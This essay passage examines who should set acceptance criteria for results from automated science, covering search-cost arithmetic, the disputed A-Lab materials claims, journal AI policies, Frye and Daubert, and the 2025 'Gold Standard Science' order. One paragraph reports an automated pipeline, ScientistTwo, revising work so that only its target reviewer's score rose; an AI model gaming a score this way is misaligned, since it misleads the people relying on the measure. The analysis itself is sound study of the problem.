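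A simplified version of the model shows why the required number of positive checks has to grow so much. Suppose each check of a false claim has a 5% chance of coming out positive. An author who wants 50 positive checks to publish must run about 1,000. If each check takes a day, few people would bother. If AI makes each check 140 times cheaper, all 1,000 cost about as much as a week's work. To make cheating as expensive as before, a journal would have to demand 140 times as many positive checks, or 7,000. In this model, the required number is meant to make cheating expensive, so 7,000 would no longer be enough if computing became even cheaper.

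The checks are already affordable. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a median cost of $56 per paper for an automated assessment of ten studies from a management journal. Interpreting the results is harder. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reanalysed 324 finance papers, and on average only 25% of the alternative analyses supported the original claim. Many of these papers would fail a rule that required most alternative analyses to support the claim, but the study warns that a low share does not make a claim false. In some cases the agents had to use different data from the original papers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

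Experts who follow up such warnings may find little wrong. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), which covers 20 studies based on a US cancer database, software flagged 55 of 579 findings as sensitive to the choice of analysis. Specialists examined ten of the flagged findings and concluded that nine did not change importantly under any defensible alternative analysis. The software saved them from reading the other 524 findings, but rejecting every flagged finding would have been a poor rule.

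### How effort moves to what the rule measures

A rule can also change what researchers work on, even if nobody cheats. Hullman bases part of her argument about AI review on a 1991 economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In it, an employee has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks makes the employee work harder on them. If the tasks compete for the same time, the employee does less of the others. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder some tasks are to measure, the smaller the bonus for the measurable ones should be, and that a fixed salary is sometimes best.

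Suppose a researcher has 40 hours to divide between robustness checks and theory for a paper. A good paper needs both, so let its value be the hours spent on checks multiplied by the hours spent on theory. A researcher who enjoys both kinds of work might spend 20 hours on each, for a value of 400. If a journal starts to reward time spent on checks and the researcher moves ten hours to them, the value falls to 30 × 10 = 300, even though the journal's measure has risen by half. The paper's value falls to zero if the researcher maximizes that measure by spending all 40 hours on checks.

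In the same model, a rule can also help. If researchers spent only five hours on checks, the paper's value would be 5 × 35 = 175, and a reward that moved ten more hours to checks would raise it to 15 × 25 = 375. Many reformers think psychology was in this position before 2011. Whether a rule helps therefore depends on how much researchers neglected the measured task before, and the best reward may be smaller than it first appears.

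Automated systems are likely to respond more strongly to rewards than people do. Most human researchers do some work that nobody rewards, out of curiosity, pride or concern for their colleagues' opinions. A pipeline that selects for a score keeps whatever raises it and drops everything else. For example, ScientistTwo's second round of revision raised only the score of the reviewer it was trying to satisfy. But more computing power lets a pipeline do more checks without giving up other work. The trade-off between the two remains where time is scarce, as it is for the experts who have to read the results.

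### A coded test for new materials

The A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had a written criterion built into its experimental cycle. Nathan Szymanski, Bernardus Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Computer models predicted stable compounds that nobody had made, and software proposed recipes for them. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured how the products scattered X-rays. Every crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks, so a program could compare each measured pattern with the expected one.

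An attempt counted as a success if the program estimated that the target compound made up more than half of the product. Otherwise the system could try another recipe. In 17 days the laboratory reported success with 41 of its 58 targets.

Specialists soon disputed the identifications. Josh Leeman, Yuhan Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had produced no new materials. They found that the automated analysis often fitted the data badly. They also found a more systematic error in the predictions, which assumed that each element in a compound occupies its own positions in the crystal. In many compounds, two metals share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew a number of these disordered versions. An ordered crystal and its disordered relative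 can produce patterns that differ only in some weak extra peaks, so the program could accept a known disordered compound as a new ordered one.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Leeman and colleagues did not dispute that the robots had made compounds without human help, which they had, but did dispute the claim that had attracted attention, that the compounds were new.

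The rule was clear enough for a machine to apply, and anyone could have checked that 41 attempts passed. But it measured how well a pattern matched the expected one, which was a proxy for having made a new compound. Retrying failed recipes could lead to more false passes, because each attempt was another chance to make something that only resembled the target.

### Hidden tests, complete logs and stricter thresholds

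One remedy is to test results on data the system has never seen, as Chen and colleagues did with the benchmark they withheld from their agents. This catches methods that work only on the data used to develop them. But a hidden test becomes less reliable if the system learns its score and tries again. Suppose 150 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 74% by luck. Bertran and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that repeated use of one dataset can mislead an analyst even if no single step looks unsound. The organiser therefore has to limit attempts or keep replacing the questions, which is expensive when each question needs a new experiment.

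A complete log lets readers see how much searching took place. Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI-generated analysis to disclose the exact prompts along with the code and data, and to report a range of reasonable analyses. For its mathematics results, OpenAI gave the approximate number of problems attempted but did not release its prompts or the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group had recommended both, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland thinks people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to repeat the results.

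Even an honest operator's log can leave things out. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 of their analysts' decisions into a fixed list of categories, about a third fit none of them. At least one decision outside the list changed the conclusion. A form covering only the usual choices would have missed it, so the log should record the code and the steps themselves. A dishonest operator could still run the search on another computer and log only the last attempt, unless somebody else controls the data.

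Stricter thresholds make a wide search safer if readers know how wide it was, but they also reject more true results. Even with e-values, the system has to count every test. No threshold protects against an equipment fault like OPERA's loose cable.

Operators can also test the rule itself. The A-Lab team could have put known disordered compounds among its samples without identifying them to the program, then counted how many it reported as new. This would have measured how often the criterion failed before anyone relied on it. But someone would first have had to suspect that disorder might cause errors, and it took specialists in crystal structure to raise that possibility.

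## Who should set the criteria

The A-Lab's builders wrote the test that their own laboratory had to pass, and specialists outside the project found the fault in it. Writing a good criterion requires knowing how results go wrong, but the people who know this best often benefit when results pass. The candidates for setting the criteria also differ in who can overrule them.

| Who sets the criterion | What they know | What they stand to gain | Whom they answer to |
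|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the system works and how it has failed | Customers, investment and fame if many results pass | Managers, investors and customers |
| Journals and conferences | What a field has published and what it considers careful work | Submissions, fees and prestige | Publishers and scholarly societies |
| Courts | How to hear both sides, but seldom the science | Little from either verdict | Higher courts and legislatures |
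| Governments | Which public decisions depend on the result | Findings that support their policies | Voters, legislatures and courts |
| Specialists in a field | Which errors are typical | Protection for their own theories and methods | Mostly one another |

### Developers

Developers already set criteria, whether or not they mean to. They know the software best and can correct a bad threshold in an afternoon. But they can lower a good one just as quickly, which gives them more results to announce, and outsiders may not notice.

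The people who build an automated reviewer may not fully control its criteria. Lee (2026) points out in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* that scientists who build one on a commercial language model can change its instructions but not the model itself. If the company updates the model, the reviewer may become stricter or more lenient without anyone deciding that it should.

A developer's interests can also affect standards that apply to everyone. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading papers by whether the best available pipeline could have produced them. A company could make this standard easier for its own papers to meet by keeping its strongest system out of the comparison. The proposal would require a company to disclose the gap between its strongest system and the best available one, but only the company knows how large that gap is.

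### Journals, conferences and arXiv

Venues' rules on AI mostly concern who wrote a text and who answers for it, rather than whether its claims are true. These were some of their published policies at the end of 2025:

| Venue | Papers | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nature journals | A language model cannot be an author, and authors must report its use unless it only polished the language | Reviewers should not upload manuscripts to generative AI tools |
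| Science journals | Authors may use AI if they disclose how | Reviewers may not use AI to write reviews |
| ICLR (2026 conference) | Authors must disclose any use of language models and answer for the content | Reviewers have the same duties |
| arXiv, which posts papers without peer review | Authors must report significant use of generative AI, take full responsibility and not list a program as an author | Not applicable |

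In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section also stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. Language models had made such papers easy to produce, and the volunteers who screen submissions could not keep up. The rule leaves the decision to reviewers at journals and conferences, who also have too many papers to review.

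Medical journal editors exclude AI tools from authorship because a tool can't be accountable for the work. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues agree, but note that the person who ran the pipeline then becomes accountable for output they may not have directed or checked. Naming a human author gives critics somebody to blame, which Hull's account of scientific careers requires, but it doesn't show that anyone examined the result.

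Disclosure rules also depend on authors being honest when they have little reason to be. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues cite an analysis of 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% disclosed AI use although 70% of journals required it. *We must set the rules for AI use in scientific writing* (Chalhoub, 2025) cites an estimate that at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024 showed signs of language models. If that share applied to the 75,000 papers, about 10,000 of them would have used AI, but only about 75 disclosed it. The two figures come from different samples, and some of the use may have been copy-editing that didn't need to be declared, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain all of it.

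Chalhoub wants random audits, detection software and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Penalties based on detection software can easily fall on the wrong people. An early detector from OpenAI caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 papers were AI-written, it would flag 52 of them and 72 of the 800 human-written papers, so most of the accusations would be false. Newer detectors may be much better, but even a perfect one would show only whether someone used AI to write the paper.

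A reader complained that the article left out who should set the rules. In practice, each venue sets its own, and authors who dislike them can submit elsewhere. This limits both the harm a bad policy can do and the good a strict one can do.

### Courts

Judges can't leave a scientific dispute open for decades, so US courts have had to write criteria for evidence they are poorly equipped to assess. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant offered a lie-detector test based on blood pressure as evidence. A federal appeals court refused it because a technique had to have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". The Frye test turns an institutional filter, acceptance by a field, into a legal requirement. Judges then don't have to evaluate the science, but somebody has to decide which field counts. For example, bite-mark examiners may all accept bite-mark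 comparison while statisticians don't.

The Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug against morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data, against more than 30 published studies that had found no link. The lower courts had excluded these experts under Frye. The Supreme Court told judges to assess the reliability of the experts' reasoning themselves, and suggested five questions:

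- Can scientists test the theory or technique, and have they done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do standards control how people use it?
- Do scientists in the field generally accept it?

Peer review is therefore one consideration among several. The court wrote that reviewers can help find flaws but that publication is not essential, since some sound ideas are too new or too specialised to have been published. The court assigned no weights to the criteria on its list, just as Kuhn assigned none to his, and it called the inquiry flexible. Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, admitted that he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on "falsifiability", and suspected that some other judges would not either.

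He was right about many judges. In *Asking the Gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges. Most supported the task Daubert gives them, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rates. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, the old Frye test. In *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, Cheng and Yoon (2005) looked for a practical difference between the two standards. If Daubert were stricter, defendants sued in states that still used Frye should have tried harder to move their cases to federal court. Cheng and Yoon found no sign that they did.

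Judges have also applied the list unevenly. In 2009 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, reported that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to one individual with high certainty. Courts had admitted evidence from the other methods for decades, often without asking for an error rate. When the federal courts amended their rule on expert testimony in 2023, the committee responsible explained that many judges had wrongly let juries decide whether an expert's method was reliable.

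So a written list did not make judges apply its criteria, partly because they had to interpret terms such as "testable" without training. An automated system's operator could at least report an error rate, which is one of the things the Supreme Court told judges to consider. Huang and colleagues measured how often POPPER accepted false hypotheses by giving it shuffled data. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft rule that would hold some machine-generated evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony when no expert presents it.

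### The "Gold Standard Science" order

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14303, which the government published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It applies to the science that US federal agencies conduct, use and communicate. The order sets nine tenets for such science:

1. Other people can reproduce the results.
2. The work is transparent.
3. Researchers report errors and uncertainty.
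4. They collaborate, including with people from other disciplines.
5. They question their own findings and assumptions.
6. They frame hypotheses so that evidence could falsify them.
7. Unbiased peers review the work.
8. Negative results count as useful outcomes.
9. Nobody involved has a conflict of interest.

In one of the order's examples of past failures, the National Marine Fisheries Service used a worst-case projection for a whale population even though it thought the projection was "very likely" wrong. An appeals court overturned the resulting opinion. Government scientists do not always weigh evidence neutrally, so a rule against such practices has a legitimate purpose.

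Scientists objected mainly to how the nine tenets are enforced, and few objected to the tenets themselves. Each agency head designates a "senior appointee", usually a political appointee, to direct the process for evaluating alleged violations, correcting scientific information and referring employees for discipline. The agency may not use any other process for this unless the law requires otherwise. The appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to.

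FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), a statement from a federation of behavioural science societies, complains that the order does nothing to prevent political interference before scientists release findings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump’s Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* claims that appointees can now reclassify inconvenient research as misconduct. The order does not directly support this claim, because it limits misconduct to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism and excludes honest differences of opinion. But these appointees also oversee how their agencies apply the definition.

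Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has answered that people appointed to represent the public should help direct taxpayer-funded research. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), he also accused critics of caring more about their preferred policies than about procedures that support rigour. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, the free-market think tank CEI praises the order for telling agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting views.

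Daniel (2025), in *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*, found that the agencies' initial plans mostly continued or expanded older policies. But the National Institutes of Health considered whether to stop approving the scientific content of its researchers' papers and check only whether the papers complied with policy.

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) covers its work between August 2025 and January 2026. The report states that the agency follows the tenets of Gold Standard Science in all its scientific work but is still developing ways to measure this. Nine of the 11 activities listed count as "collaborative and interdisciplinary", and only one, a plan to assess the toxicity of fluoride, counts as structured for falsifiability.

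Critics think officials apply the standard selectively. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026) describes two decisions about vaccines. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promised "gold standard science" when he replaced all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccination. The new committee largely abandoned a written framework for weighing different kinds of evidence, so it could consider weak studies alongside large randomised trials. The acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) delayed a study that found COVID-19 vaccines reduced hospitalisations by 55%, reportedly because he wanted a randomised trial. A White House spokesman replied that the administration was keeping political agendas out of policymaking.

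In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, an article for an advocacy group, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) add that the government cited the order when it redirected climate.gov visitors to another site, but did not explain which tenet climate.gov had broken. The CDC's website now states that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, because studies have not ruled out the possibility that they do. No number of studies could completely rule out even a very small effect, so requiring this would block almost any claim of safety.

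These examples come from critics and don't show how officials treated other studies, but they do reveal a weakness that the order shares with any list of broad principles. Two people who disagree about a vaccine study can also disagree about whether it is "skeptical of its findings" enough. The nine tenets are written down but are not codified rules in the sense used here, so whoever has the authority to interpret them can decide the result. A rule proposed in May 2026 would extend that authority to research grants. The Lens' *Science Is Under Attack. But Scientists Are Speaking Up* (2026), an opinion piece against the rule, argues that it would reduce expert review panels to advising political appointees.

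### Lysenko's control of Soviet biology

The standard example of the danger of political control of science is the case of Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics. He claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their environment, and promised to improve harvests quickly. Stalin supported him. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and an opponent of Lysenko, was arrested in 1940 and died in prison in 1943.

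At a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. The announcement ended the debate, and officials closed genetics laboratories, dismissed geneticists and stopped the teaching of genetics. Lysenko lost his protection only when Khrushchev fell from power in 1964. A commission of scientists then inspected his experimental farm and found that its records did not support his claims.

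The Soviet leadership endorsed one theory and banned its rival, whereas the American order's nine tenets concern procedure and do not name a correct conclusion. American scientists can publish in independent journals, find other employers, sue the government and criticise it in the press, as many have done, and nobody has gone to prison under the order for defending a scientific theory.

In both cases, officials who want particular results also influence who decides whether a result is acceptable, and they control many of the decision-makers' jobs. Soviet biology shows how long an error can last when no outsider can reopen the question. It is also a reason not to leave acceptance to scientific institutions without further conditions, because the academy that endorsed Lysenko was one. Longino's requirement that agreement must not come from political power would have ruled out the academy's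 endorsement.

### Criteria used for the wrong purpose

A criterion can mislead even if its authors are honest and independent. Lee describes an error that the philosophical literature calls "inference by false ascent", which has three steps:

1. Somebody designs a measure for a specific purpose.
2. People redescribe it as a measure of something more general.
3. They use it for another purpose that the general description covers but the measure does not suit.

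The journal impact factor began as a way for librarians to decide which journals to buy. People came to see it as a measure of scientific impact, and then used it to judge individual articles and their authors.

Her main example is a group of machine-learning models published in 2020 that predict whether a study will replicate. Their developers trained them on 96 psychology studies and tested them on 317 others, and the models' predictions were right 65% to 78% of the time. The developers counted a study as replicated if the team that repeated it judged that it had replicated, partly because every project had recorded this judgement, which gave them more data. They recommended the models for estimating how much confidence a finding deserves.

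That purpose may call for a different label. The teams judged that 39% of the studies in the training data had replicated, but 68% showed a significant effect when researchers combined the original and new data. If the 68% includes all of the 39%, a model that predicted the teams' judgements perfectly would be wrong about the combined evidence for 29 of every 100 studies. Its accuracy score would not reveal these errors, because the score is also based on the teams' judgements.

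Supporters of the teams' judgement can reply that the combined figure includes the original data, which journals may have selected for positive results. Lee accepts that scientists can agree on the evidence and still disagree about which measure suits the purpose. She therefore proposes a norm, "Critically Engaged Pragmatism", under which scientific communities keep questioning what each evaluation tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose. The norm has the same aim as Hullman's demand that designers state their assumptions, but it makes the whole community responsible.

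Lee contrasts two views on who should choose a measure's purpose. The philosopher Julian Reiss thinks the public should choose it for measures that inform policy, while Longino wants scientists to debate their own goals. Kratsios's argument about democracy is strongest if Reiss is right. Voters may reasonably decide that a chemical assessment should protect children rather than the average adult, but their decision doesn't make an appointee better able to judge whether the evidence shows that a given dose harms children.

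The phrase "gold standard" can lead to the same error. Doctors often call randomised trials the gold standard for finding out whether a treatment causes an improvement. Mother Jones' *The Problem With Trump Promoting “Gold Standard Science”* (2026) argues that what counts as a gold standard has always depended on the question being asked, and that using the phrase for science in general wrongly suggests a single hierarchy of evidence.

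### Certifying the result and the human contribution separately

According to Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, publication also certifies both that a result meets a field's standards and that a qualified person contributed enough to claim it. When people did all the research, reviewers could judge both together. An automated science system can produce a sound result that no person contributed much to, so their proposal separates the two judgements.

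In the first layer, reviewers judge quality as they do now, whoever or whatever produced the work. In the second, they compare the contribution with what the best available pipeline could have done at the time:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | A pipeline could have produced it | A catalogue of how closely gene activity in mice matches human gene activity in several diseases |
| B | It needed human judgement at identifiable stages | Recognising that a mismatch may arise because mice and humans have different proportions of one type of blood cell |
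| C | It needed an idea that contradicted the field's consensus | The argument that language models could rely on "attention" alone, without processing words one at a time |

To make the comparison concrete, each field would choose a set of problems, and an independent body would run the best pipelines on them, perhaps every three months. Journals would publish the best results in a section for fully automated work. They would keep each version of the comparison, so that a paper from 2026 would always be judged against what machines could do in 2026.

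The proposal reduces the incentive to hide the use of a pipeline, because authors who admit to it would no longer risk rejection for that reason. Readers who only need a reliable result could ignore the grade. But the proposal does little to establish whether a result is reliable, because its first layer is ordinary peer review, which the NeurIPS experiments showed to be inconsistent. The framework was tested on only two invented cases.

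Another problem is that reviewers are supposed to award grade C when a paper is submitted, yet Lu, Karanjai and colleagues concede that people can recognise such ideas only in retrospect, since most reviewers would at first consider them poorly supported. The physicists in Polanyi's example, who ignored Rayleigh's hydrogen experiments, would have had the same difficulty.

### One standard or many

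Outsiders can understand a universal standard, and no field can exempt itself from it. Such a standard also suits a research agent that moves between subjects. But a standard that covers both particle physics and history has to be vague, and experience with Daubert and the nine tenets suggests that people apply vague standards according to their training or interests.

Specialists can write much more precise criteria, such as particle physicists' five-sigma threshold or the vaccine committee's abandoned framework. But they may also protect a bad method because their careers depend on it, as the bite-mark example shows. Someone from outside the field needs the right to challenge their criteria and, ideally, to test them on cases with known answers.

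Universal rules can be combined with field-specific ones if the universal rules cover only what people can check in any subject. Every operator could be required to report all attempts, keep the records, state in advance what would count against a claim, and disclose who chose the criterion and what they gain from it. Each field would then set its own error rates, controls and definition of a successful replication.

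How easily people can revise a criterion depends on who controls it:

| Criterion | Who can revise it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's threshold | The developer | By a software update, perhaps unannounced |
| A venue's AI policy | Editors or conference organisers | Within months (Science banned AI-written text in January 2023 and allowed it with disclosure that November) |
| The federal rule on expert evidence | The Supreme Court and Congress, usually after a committee's proposal | Over several years, with public comment |
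| An executive order | The current president or a later one | By a signature (the 2025 order restored the integrity policies of January 2021) |
| A field's own benchmark | An editorial board, with an independent body running the tests | Every few months, if the two-layer proposal works as planned |

If criteria can be revised quickly, mistakes in them can be fixed sooner, but whoever controls the criteria can also change them to suit a result. Publishing each version with its date would reduce this risk. A pipeline should finish each study under the version in force when the study began. If specialists later find a fault in that version, the pipeline's operator should recheck every result that passed under it.
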